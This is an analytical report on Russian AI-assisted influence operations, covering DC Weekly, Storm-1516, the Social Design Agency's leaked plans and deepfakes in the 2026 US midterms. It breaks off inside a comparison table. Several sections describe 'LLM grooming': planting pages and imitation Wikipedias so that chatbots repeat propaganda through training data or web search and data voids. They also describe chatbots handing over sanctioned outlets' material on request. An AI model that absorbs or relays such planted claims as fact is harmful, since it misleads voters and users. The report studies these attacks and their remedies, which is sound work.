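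The operators also changed their sources. Before September, they relied on a few sites that already had the slant they wanted. With AI, they could add that slant to a Fox News article or translate an article from Russian state media.

Wack and colleagues conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics after the change, but their main measure of this is questionable. They used a statistical model that divides each article's content among 28 topics, and then calculated the entropy of each article:

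H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article entirely about one topic scores zero, and an article that mixes topics scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 per cent, though they call it almost double. But this measures how mixed each article is, not how varied the site is. A site that published 28 articles, each on a different topic, would average zero. The change of sources is better evidence of a wider range.

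Another test compared articles from June and October 2023. A separate language model rated how likely each article was to mention a given subject, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the average for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October could have caused these changes, so Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, and the increases for guns and crime remained large. They could not tell whether coverage of crime rose because the operators wanted more of it or because of a bias in the software.

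Wack and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults, balanced by age, gender and party, to test whether the new articles were more convincing. They randomly picked ten articles about the invasion of Ukraine from each period. Participants read DC Weekly's text, rated their agreement with its main claim from 1 to 5, and rated the website's credibility.

People who read articles from either period agreed with the claims considerably more than people who had not read them. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513). With only ten articles from each period, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

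The experiment compared the AI text with older articles, most of which DC Weekly had plagiarized from professional partisan writers. A language model from 2023 roughly equalled them. This is weak evidence of what a 2026 model could do, and nobody has repeated the experiment with the site's successors.

### Volume, quality and cost

The evidence is strongest that operators use AI to produce more content. DC Weekly and Operation Overload both produced much more after they adopted AI, though AI does not explain all of the increase. Many people on the Russian side also hope to use AI this way. RUSI's *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare* finds that Wagner affiliates, hacktivists and pro-Russia influencers often describe it as a way to overwhelm opponents with the quantity of content.

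Publishing in volume helps operators more in some places than in others. Most of DC Weekly's thousands of articles were there to make the site look like a working newspaper, so that visitors would believe the dozen or more invented stories it was set up to spread, including the one about Zelensky's yachts. On X, however, posting many similar messages can get an account removed. Two Six Technologies found that Russian and Chinese operators there were using AI less to post in bulk than to add pictures and make accounts behave more like people.

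AI has clearly made propaganda read and sound better. A Russian speaker can now publish fluent German, and a cloned voice is more convincing than an actor's imitation. Evidence that AI has made propaganda more persuasive is harder to find. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles by foreign propagandists with articles by GPT-3 in an experiment on Americans. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive. When a person improved the instructions or selected the best results, they were, under certain conditions, as persuasive as the originals. Wack and colleagues found much the same with a real campaign. In both studies AI matched human propagandists but did not surpass them, though both used models that are now several generations old.

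Nobody has published figures on how much money AI saves these operations, but one can compare the labour involved. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* notes that the Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people who worked through 470 pages, accounts and groups and published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak in 2016. DC Weekly alone averaged about 94 articles a day in 2023, or roughly 660 a week.

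This comparison overstates AI's contribution. The agency's staff wrote comments, drew memes and kept up false identities, which is harder than rewording someone else's news. DC Weekly was also publishing in bulk before it used AI, by copying and pasting, which costs almost nothing. AI gave the site a wider choice of articles to steal and helped it hide the copying, because a reader who searched for a sentence would no longer find the original. AI probably saved Operation Overload more, since it would otherwise have needed voice actors and illustrators.

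AI does not reduce some of the other expenses. The Social Research Center still needed local employees, and Storm-1516 still pays people with large followings to share its stories.

### Has AI given the campaigns new abilities?

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) judged that AI had brought influence campaigns no "breakthrough capabilities", which fits these cases. Operation Overload was stealing logos before it cloned voices, and DC Weekly was stealing articles before it used a model to reword them. GTIG had reached the same view in February, when it reviewed the last quarter of 2025 and found that AI was making hackers more productive.

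However, GTIG does not define a breakthrough. It saw operators ask for articles, images and code but had not found the results in circulation, so it could not say how well they worked. The report's summary also makes AI sound more important than the evidence in the body does. It says that operators are using deepfakes "at scale" to fabricate the appearance of public agreement, and gives Operation Overload as the example. The passage on Operation Overload describes suspected voice cloning in the videos GTIG had identified, but gives no figures for scale.

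A campaign can also do more damage by producing more fakes of a familiar kind. A fact-checker who used to receive 19 a month and now receives 73 has almost four times as many to check.

Google Threat Intelligence Group has since published two more trackers, *From Prompting to Autonomy* in September 2026 and *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* in November. The November edition opens with threat actors who are moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents that work on their own. This is a much stronger claim about AI than the May edition made about propaganda, but it concerns threat actors in general, and influence operators may not have crossed the threshold that hackers have. Still, it makes the May judgement of "no breakthrough" look dated. That judgement is a fair description of influence campaigns in early 2026, but it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding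 about the end of the year.

### Chinese and open-weight models

Most of what is known about operators' use of chatbots comes from the companies that run the chatbots, so the evidence is skewed. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the Burke Institute's promoters had to disguise their location to use it. They could have avoided detection by OpenAI by using an open-weight model or a Chinese company's chatbot instead. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports therefore cover only operators who chose American services and were caught.

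Others have good reasons to choose differently. RUSI found that many pro-Russia actors worry about Western dominance of AI and fear that the technology could turn Russians against their own government. The work also doesn't require an advanced model. DC Weekly did its rewriting with a model whose output identified it as GPT-3, and anyone can now download a better one for free. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence tested a range of models for *Beyond Spam Bots* and found that all of them, including Chinese and open-weight ones, could be misused to some degree.

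That was a laboratory test, so it does not show which models Russian campaigns have chosen. The GRU reportedly paid for servers that could run a language model for Storm-1516, but the campaign also needs servers for its websites.

The pictures of rioting migrants are similarly ambiguous. Black Forest Labs sells access to Flux online and also lets people download some versions. The company says that it adds metadata, hidden information in the file that marks a picture as AI-generated, but the researchers found none in the campaign's images. The operators may have run their own copy of Flux and left the metadata out. They may equally have used the online version and lost the metadata when they posted the pictures, since social media platforms often remove it.

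## Do chatbots repeat the material, and is that intended?

At least one Russian contractor that uses AI to make propaganda also wants to influence what chatbots tell people. The Social Design Agency (SDA) listed this among its goals for 2026, in papers that later leaked. Estimates of how often chatbots repeat Russian claims range from 5 per cent to 71 per cent, mostly because researchers asked different kinds of question and counted different things.

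### Training data and web search

Planted text can reach a chatbot's answer through its training data, the huge collection of text a model learns from. Developers gather much of this text automatically from the web, so if operators publish a claim often enough, a future model may learn it. Researchers call a deliberate attempt to do this "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) that run chatbots. The method is slow and uncertain because operators have to wait for the next model and cannot tell whether its developer has filtered out their pages.

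The best evidence that state media can influence models in this way concerns China. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, describes a study in *Nature* of how state control of the media affects what models write. According to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, popular models have adopted the biases of governments that control the flow of information, particularly when they answer in those countries' languages. But a government that controls most of what is published in a language has a large advantage over a covert network adding articles to the English or German web. The research makes the training route credible for answers in Russian, but much less so in languages that Moscow does not dominate.

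Many chatbots also search the web while they answer and summarise some of the pages they find. An operator can exploit this with a single page that ranks well for the right question, and the page can affect answers on the day it goes online. It has a lot of competition on a subject that hundreds of newspapers have covered, but almost none in a data void, a subject with so little reliable material online that a search returns whatever someone has planted there.

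Every invented event begins in a data void, because no honest reporter has written about it. Fact-checkers may debunk it within days, or never if the claim is too obscure. Until they do, a chatbot that looks for a second source may find only copies of the original story. Eighteen related Armenian sites, for example, published the same false story about Nikol Pashinyan in May 2026.

### The leaked plans

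The 73 SDA files that Baker and Bengani examined for Bloomberg date from May 2023 to April 2026. Several other accounts rely on the same leak, so these reports do not confirm one another. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) reported on it a month before Bloomberg. The files came from a communications platform that Kremlin and SDA employees used, according to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, and the news outlet Delfi Estonia obtained them. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections* passes on a German report about the SDA's planned Wikipedia clone.

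*Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) covers a different leak that is easy to confuse with this one. It describes an AI assistant that the FSB wanted its officers to use for looking up people and events, which would have combined media monitoring with closed databases. The contractor never delivered a working system.

The SDA papers are probably genuine. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they thought so, and Baker and Bengani used old internet address records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the agency's screenshots had existed. Almost all of the sites shared a Russian address that also appears in the papers. But Laine and colleagues warn that many files name no author, so a given plan may have come from the SDA, the Presidential Administration or somewhere else.

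Some of the agency's plans went well beyond publishing. One file describes "Operation Pig's Head", in which six operatives left severed pig heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris in September 2025. A Serbian court later convicted three men over it. Another file contains a plan to desecrate a statue of Charles de Gaulle in the name of Ukrainian nationalists, which apparently was never carried out. The pig-head operation shows that the agency acts on some of its plans, so its papers deserve more weight than boasts to a client usually do.

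The files also contain an internal assessment of a Storm-1516 story about a flat in Dubai that Zelensky had supposedly bought for his mother. According to the assessment, 19 "project contractors" shared the claim. As with the yacht story, the SDA may have worked with Storm-1516 or merely taken credit for its success, but the mention of contractors makes cooperation more likely.

### What the agency built

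The plans for chatbots are in a file called "Projects 2026", which lists eight projects. A published translation, *Projects 2026*, gives the monthly targets and the progress the agency claimed. The table compares these targets and claims, and a separate proposal for Armenia, with what journalists found.

| Project | What the papers plan or claim | What journalists found outside the papers |
|---|---|---|
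| Imitation Wikipedia for Germany | Over 200,000 pages in a database; 100 articles to be edited a month | No site identified; the papers do not name one |
| Imitation Wikipedia for Armenia | Over 50,000 pages in a database; 5,000 visitors a day within three months | Three sites with pages copied from Wikipedia |
| "Training" of AI platforms | Six platforms, with a target of 500 a month for each country | No evidence that it took place |
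| False think tank | Sites in four languages; 230 texts a month | One site in English, the "World Center for Strategic Studies" |
| Tracking of opinion leaders | Daily republishing of posts by French opposition figures | Similar tracking sites for Britain and Germany |

The German project may be less advanced than some reports suggest. Baker and Bengani write that the SDA said it had created 200,000 web pages, but in the translation the pages are in a database and the agency is still assembling its material. Wikipedia allows reuse, so anyone can copy 200,000 of its pages, but the copy would become propaganda only through editing. At 100 articles a month, editing them all would take the agency more than 160 years, so it presumably meant to edit only the pages that mattered.

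The evidence on Armenia is better. The three sites were registered in January 2026, and their pages about Armenia were in Russian. One page, on the Armenian diaspora, left out Wikipedia's references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The company that hosted this site had an office in Turkey, and the SDA's proposal had called for Turkish hosting to hide the Russian connection. News sites run by SNG-Media, which works with the SDA according to a leaked brochure, credited pictures to the site. So many links are unlikely to be a coincidence, though they don't prove that the SDA built the sites. The hosting provider suspended all three on 9 June, two days after Pashinyan won the election.

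The file does not explain what "training" an AI platform means. Outsiders cannot retrain ChatGPT or Gemini. Perhaps the agency's staff intended to paste the edited articles into chatbots and ask questions about them, which would not normally change what the chatbots tell other people. The papers show that the SDA wanted to influence chatbots and had set a quota for it, but not that it had a working method.

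An imitation Wikipedia is also an odd way to get material into chatbots' answers. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that such copies rarely last because they have too few editors to keep them up to date. A copy meant for search engines and chatbots would not need loyal readers, but it would still have to outrank the original, and the subjects people look up in Wikipedia are seldom data voids. The approach is more likely to work in smaller languages. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, suggested to Bloomberg that AI companies may lack specialists in those languages who could keep manipulative sources out of the training data.

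There is less direct evidence of what the Pravda network's operators want. EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's project on Russian disinformation, treats the network as part of a deliberate attempt to corrupt chatbots' answers. The network's huge output and small human readership fit that theory, but they would also make sense if the operators were contractors paid by volume.

### Why the tests disagree

In March 2025 two NewsGuard analysts reported that ten leading AI tools had repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33 per cent of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*). This figure made LLM grooming widely known.

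Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. For their own study, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site.

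All 34 of those citations came in response to narrow questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. None came from the three questions about well-known claims that reputable media had debunked. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids explained the citations better than grooming did. They also argued that an operator trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda network republishes pro-Kremlin material on a subject whether or not Western media have covered it.

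The finding about narrow questions is convincing, but it does not show whether anyone intended the result. An operator can fill a data void on purpose, but a network that republishes everything will also fill many without targeting them. The citations are also weak evidence about training data, because a model that had learned a claim in training could repeat it without linking to anything. The 5 per cent figure is more relevant to training data, and it suggests that grooming had achieved little by April 2025, at least in English.

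The highest figures come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit group. The group chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media barely covered, and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. Each model gave 128 answers. Claude repeated a contested or false claim in 70 per cent of its answers, and Mistral did so in 71 per cent.

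One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to the Global Disinformation Index, it had not. In one test, Mistral answered that it had, citing the Russian defence ministry. Claude also quoted the ministry's claim, but added that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. When the researchers asked Mistral the question eight times, it sometimes stated the capture as fact, sometimes attributed it to the ministry with or without a warning, and sometimes said there was no evidence for it. If the researchers asked every question eight times, the 128 answers came from only 16 questions, a small sample of subjects.

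The figure of about 70 per cent includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60 per cent and presented it as true in 28 per cent. Mistral flagged or contradicted it in 20 per cent and presented it as true in 48 per cent. Claude therefore stated a contested or false claim as fact in about 20 per cent of all 128 answers, and Mistral in about 34 per cent. The group's announcement says that the models did this "on occasion", which understates how often Mistral did it.

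The largest test found much lower rates. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarises the study, which was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, and five models gave nearly 90,000 answers, about three per model to each question. Even on questions drawn from propaganda, fewer than 10 per cent of the answers agreed with the Kremlin's line, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it.

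### How the questions set the percentage

Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 70 per cent of its answers about data voids (subjects with little reliable coverage) and in 2 per cent of its answers about well-covered subjects. Three researchers each ask it 1,000 questions, with different proportions of the two kinds of subject.

| Invented test | Questions on data voids | Questions on well-covered subjects | Answers that repeat a claim | Result |
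|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data voids only | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 70% |
| Half and half | 500 | 500 | 350 + 10 = 360 | 36% |
| Few data voids | 50 | 950 | 35 + 19 = 54 | 5.4% |

The chatbot is the same in every row. Even if all three researchers report their results accurately, newspapers could turn those results into one headline about the chatbot mostly spreading propaganda and another about it hardly ever doing so.

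Results also depend on how the questions are worded. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue ran 300 queries about the war in Ukraine, in five languages, through ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. It found material from Russian state-attributed sources in 18 per cent of the answers. The share was just over 10 per cent for neutral questions and almost a quarter for questions designed to draw out pro-Russian views.

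But the choice of questions does not fully explain the difference in results. Ten of the 13 questions Alyukov and colleagues asked were narrow, yet only 5 per cent of the answers supported false claims. The Global Disinformation Index used a looser count, but even its stricter figures, 20 and 34 per cent, are several times higher. It also tested different models, more than a year later, on subjects it had picked because they lacked reliable coverage. Running both sets of questions on the same models would show how much each difference matters, but nobody has done this.

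How often real users meet these claims depends on how often they ask about data voids. AI companies could work this out from their records, and Alyukov and colleagues ask them to publish aggregated data. Most people probably ask about subjects in the news, so Greene and Shapiro's figures are the better guide to ordinary use. The Global Disinformation Index's figures are a better guide to what happens when someone sees a strange story on X and asks a chatbot whether it is true.

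### Citations and language

Citing a Russian source is different from agreeing with it, though headlines often blur the two. A chatbot may cite RT, for example, to report what the Russian government claims. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (July 2026) reported researchers' warnings about such citations. Their concern is still fair, because a link can lend a source authority.

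In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots directly for material from sanctioned outlets. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok provided it, with summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. The test shows that people can use chatbots to get around the EU's ban, but it did not measure whether chatbots give propaganda to people who haven't asked for it.

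The sources a chatbot cites can depend on the language of the question. Researchers at NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) reports that 34.6 per cent of the answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely identified these sources as linked to a state.

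Two of the study's results count against the most alarming account of the Pravda network. Most of the hostile citations were to open state media and official institutions, and only 1 per cent were to the network. The share of answers with hostile citations also did not rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants find sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. The lack of a rise is weaker evidence, because an operation that had published steadily for years would not produce one either.

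The study also shows that data voids are only part of the explanation, since the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, offers another reason. Leading newspapers usually put their articles behind paywalls or block the programs that collect text for AI companies, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey are free to read. A chatbot may therefore have little to draw on even when newspapers have covered a subject well.

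A smaller audit, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, found a similar gap between languages. In September 2026 it recorded Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English. But answers in Russian can also be more accurate. Without web search, the Chinese model Qwen3.7 Plus correctly answered in Russian that Romania had annulled its 2024 election, but denied it in English and Romanian.

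Models also differ from one another. Desmarais (2026) reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages, and judged all four of the Mistral models it tested likely to use Russian propaganda. Mistral also did poorly on Volnoye. But few rankings stay the same across every measure. For example, ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources in ISD's test, yet Greene and Shapiro found that it rarely agreed with the Kremlin.

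### Exclusion lists and other remedies

The Global Disinformation Index proposes that AI companies keep a list of sites known to plant hostile stories and exclude those sites from chatbots' searches. It tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. The list reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one, but it did not clearly change what Claude concluded. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of the 34 answers under one condition and 13 under the other, a difference too small to be meaningful.

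A likely reason is that the same claims appear on sites that are not on the list. Operators can open a new site for a few dollars, and Storm-1516 increasingly gets its stories into genuine foreign outlets, which no company could reasonably exclude. Somebody also has to decide what belongs on a list, and a user may have good reason to ask what Russian state media are saying. The Global Disinformation Index itself accepts that chatbots may use such sources if they name the sources and add context.

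FDD wants AI companies to rank state-controlled media lower, and it wants the US government to require companies that sell it AI to be transparent about citations. Lower rankings should help where better sources exist, as they did for most of the Latvian election questions. They cannot help in a true data void, where a state outlet is the only source.

Alyukov and colleagues would rather fill the voids by supporting journalism and research on neglected subjects. They also suggest that search engines should warn both users and the chatbots that rely on search when a query has few trustworthy results. Google already shows such warnings, but inconsistently. But journalists cannot investigate every village that Russia says it has captured. Operation Overload also asks fact-checkers to write about its fakes, so filling a void can publicise the claim.

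The most practical remedy may be to say who made the claim and that nobody independent has confirmed it, as Claude did with Volnoye. A chatbot can do this without a list of banned sites and before any fact-checker has published. But it works only if the chatbot detects that its sources all go back to one ministry, which is harder when the copies are made to look like eighteen separate newspapers.

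## What happened in the 2026 US midterm campaign?

Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate on 3 November 2026, four months after Google wrote that operations against leading Western targets "may intensify". The campaign was the first large test of that forecast in the United States, which GTIG ranks first among Russia's perceived adversaries. Russian operators attacked candidates, and one of their videos had hundreds of thousands of views within a day. They had also been active before earlier American elections, so whether this activity was an increase depends on what it is compared with.

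### Celebrities against the Democrats

The first reports came in early September, when Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russia bots, warned of AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher seemed to urge people not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026) reports that the project attributed the videos to Matryoshka, the campaign also known as Operation Overload. The videos appeared on X under the logos of real news outlets and made false accusations against American politicians.

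Few people may have watched them. According to Meduza, Bloomberg found that such posts could get 200,000 views in their first hour and then no more, with hardly any likes or reposts. Real audiences don't behave like that, so the operators were probably buying or faking the views, perhaps to impress a client.

Meduza's headline also says that US intelligence blames Russia for the celebrity videos, but the article doesn't support that. Bot Blocker attributed the videos to Russia. The intelligence report that Meduza mentions was about Russia's use of AI in the campaign generally.

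### The fake accusation against James Talarico

Storm-1516 had drawn little attention in the campaign before October. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US government's centre on foreign influence, calls it "remarkably quiet" until then. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, two videos appeared on X in which a man who said he was a former pupil of James Talarico falsely accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him. Talarico, a state representative and former teacher, was the Democratic candidate for the Senate against the Republican Ken Paxton, in a race that could have decided control of the chamber.

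The account that posted the videos used a real man's name and photograph. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the man told the fact-checking site Lead Stories that the person in the video was "not me". The account dated from September and had few followers. Its profile gave a location in the United States, but X had attached a public warning that the user might be connecting through a proxy, which hides the user's real location.

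NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the videos spread. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill of Clemson University had flagged as bots shared the post immediately. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. Other accounts then linked to those posts in replies to politicians and journalists, who might have repeated the story if they had believed it.

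Alethea, a threat-intelligence company, counted roughly 857,000 views of one of the videos in the first 24 hours. Meduza, citing NBC News, reports more than 1.3 million views for a single post. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and neither shows how many viewers were Texans or how many were real people. Bloomberg found inflated counts in a different campaign, but bots were involved in this one too.

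By late 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts. Copies were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story.

Experts agree that AI was probably involved but differ on how it was used. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, thought the Talarico video was likely generated by AI. Linvill told NPR that Storm-1516 typically films a real actor and uses AI to replace the face. If the operators did that here, they still had to hire someone and write a script, so AI saved them less work than people might assume from the word "deepfake".

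### How sure is the attribution?

On 21 October, Graphika attributed the videos to Storm-1516, with high confidence according to Shalev. Linvill and Alethea reached the same conclusion. Linvill told the Associated Press that he did so because the new videos resembled the operation's earlier ones and the accounts sharing them had also shared its previous stories.

As with the Trump mannequin video of 2024, this evidence shows who spread the videos but not who made them. One of the three large accounts had advertised for paid partnerships on X. An account for hire might spread a story for anybody, so its past posts are weaker evidence than those of an account with only one client. The bots are stronger evidence, because fifteen of them shared a post from an almost unknown account as soon as it appeared. Whoever ran them probably knew the post was coming.

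The agreement among the three research groups is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they examined the same posts on the same platform. Still, no other suspect fits the evidence nearly as well, and Storm-1516 had made a very similar accusation two years earlier.

### What Gemini and Copilot told people

The morning after the videos appeared, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. According to Brandt, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. Both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms in September, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information "changes quickly". Neither company answered NewsGuard's request for comment.

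Once the video was online, "yes" was a literally true answer to a question like NewsGuard's, but it misleads a voter unless the chatbot adds that the accuser was a fake. Almost no reliable source had reported this yet, so the chatbots had little reliable information to draw on, a problem known as a data void.

Brandt writes that the models "absorbed" the content. It was too recent to have been in their training data, so it must have come from the web or from the question itself. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter, so it is unclear where its claim came from. A list of banned sites would not have helped much if the cited pages were harmless.

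She also argues that chatbots help such content reach a much broader audience than any social media post could. That goes beyond the evidence. X displayed the video hundreds of thousands of times in a day, but only Google and Microsoft know how many people asked their tools about it. Brandt is more careful about intent, and says it isn't clear that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. The operators spread the video through influencers and replies to journalists, which suggests that they were mainly targeting people.

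### Sherrod Brown and Troy Jackson

Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, was the next target. A fake television report claimed that four of his former staff members had accused him of sexual assault. It showed pictures of real people who had worked for him, including Haya Akbik, an intern some years earlier. Akbik told the Associated Press that anything the video attributed to her was "completely made up". Linvill thought Storm-1516 had likely made the video, again because of its style and the accounts that shared it. Farid found signs of AI in this video too, but called it a "fairly low-tech fake".

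On 28 October an account on X posted a similar report about Troy Jackson, the Democrat running against Senator Susan Collins in Maine. In it, the local station WABI seemed to report that Jackson had threatened to cut disobedient staff in half with a logging axe. The station's general manager told Lead Stories that WABI had not made the video and that the voice appeared to be synthetic (*FAKE WABI-TV 5 Video Falsely Claims Troy Jackson Threatened To Cut Staff*, 2026). A detection program rated the speech 99.1 per cent likely to be AI-generated, but the pictures only 12.3 per cent. Those scores are consistent with a real broadcast given a new soundtrack, the method Operation Overload used for its fake of the French lecturer Isabelle Bourdon.

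The Russian link is weaker in Jackson's case. *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), from the activist website YAC News, attributes the video to Storm-1516, but Lead Stories does not say who made it. The story about Brown had been in the national news by then, so an American with a voice generator could have copied the idea.

Americans also made fakes throughout the campaign. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an advertisement released in March by the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, in which an AI-generated Talarico speaks to camera. In June a pro-Trump group, Citizens for Sanity, released a fake of him singing in a dress. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) notes that campaigns don't have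 to disclose their use of AI. These advertisements came from known American groups, whereas the October videos hid their source. But a voter who had seen all of them would have had trouble telling which were Russian, and so might a researcher who found a copy that didn't name its source.

### What Warner and Himes said

The most senior people to blame Russia in public were Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the leading Democrats on the Senate and House intelligence committees. On 21 October they spoke to reporters about a classified assessment of foreign activity in the election. Landay (2026), in *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*, quotes Warner as saying that Russia, "similar to prior occasions, is going after Democrats". Himes called Russia's conduct "the same old, same old" and mentioned attempts to make people distrust voting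 machines.

They said the assessment showed Russia opposing candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine, not only Democrats, according to NPR. Several headlines left this out, though it suggests that Russia's motive was to weaken support for Kyiv rather than to help one party. The two motives would often lead to the same targets.

Warner also said that fake AI advertisements were hurting Talarico and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia. He was citing news reports, not the classified assessment, and Landay does not say who made the advertisements. American campaigns were producing many fakes themselves, so the remark is poor evidence that Russia targeted Ossoff.

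Both men had a partisan interest in the subject two weeks before an election, and nobody outside government can check their summary of a secret document. The summary matches what intelligence officials have said for years about Russia's preferences. But the two men also made statements that did not help their side. Himes stressed that nothing suggested any country had the ability or intention to interfere with the voting itself. They also reported better access to intelligence under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence appointed by Trump, according to *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

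*Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the lawmakers' greater worry was that Trump would use real or invented intelligence about foreign meddling to reject the result. They had asked Clayton and the head of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, for assurances that both would be available on election day, so that Himes could tell the public if the agencies had seen no such meddling.

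### The agencies' silence

The agencies said very little. Clayton's office and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters. CISA, the federal agency that helps protect elections from hacking, did not answer the Associated Press, although it had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier campaigns. As of the evening before the vote, Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, had found no statement from Clayton, the FBI or CISA that named Russia. Shalev's newsletter is hostile to Trump, and the search may have missed a statement, but the unanswered questions from Reuters and the Associated Press support the finding.

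During the 2024 campaign, officials often spoke publicly about foreign influence operations. The Justice Department announced its action against Doppelganger in September (Joffe-Block, 2024, *U.S. accuses Russia of sophisticated influence campaigns against U.S. voters*). In October, intelligence officials warned that Russia, China and Cuba were trying to influence congressional races (Klepper, 2024, *Foreign election meddling extends to Congressional races*). On the night before the presidential election, federal agencies issued a joint statement debunking two more Russian fakes (Cassidy and Swenson, 2024, *Russia and Iran ramping up influence campaigns targeting U.S. voters*).

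The government was less open in the 2022 midterms than in 2024. The Press Democrat's *US warns about foreign efforts to sway American voters* describes a warning about Russia and China that officials sent to state and local authorities in September 2022. The public learned of it because the Associated Press obtained it. So 2024 may have been unusually open, but in 2026 voters had to rely on researchers, fact-checkers and two opposition politicians, and Republicans who distrusted all of them had no statement from Trump's officials to consult.

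### Compared with 2022 and 2024

Russian operators targeted the 2022 midterms even though the vote came less than nine months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Axios' *Russian disinformation campaigns again targeting midterms* (2022) reported that several security companies had found Russian campaigns, some aimed at close races for the Senate and for governor. The New York Times' *Russia reactivates its trolls and bots ahead of Tuesday's midterms* (2022) described an account on the social network Gab, under the name "Nora Berka", that resumed posting that August after a year of silence. Graphika's *Same Schmitz, Different Day* tied one of the campaigns to people who had worked with the Internet Research Agency and found that the campaign had achieved "minimal traction online".

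| Election | What Russian operators did | What federal agencies said in public before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 midterms | Inflammatory posts and cartoons about close races | Little about specific fakes; a warning to local officials leaked |
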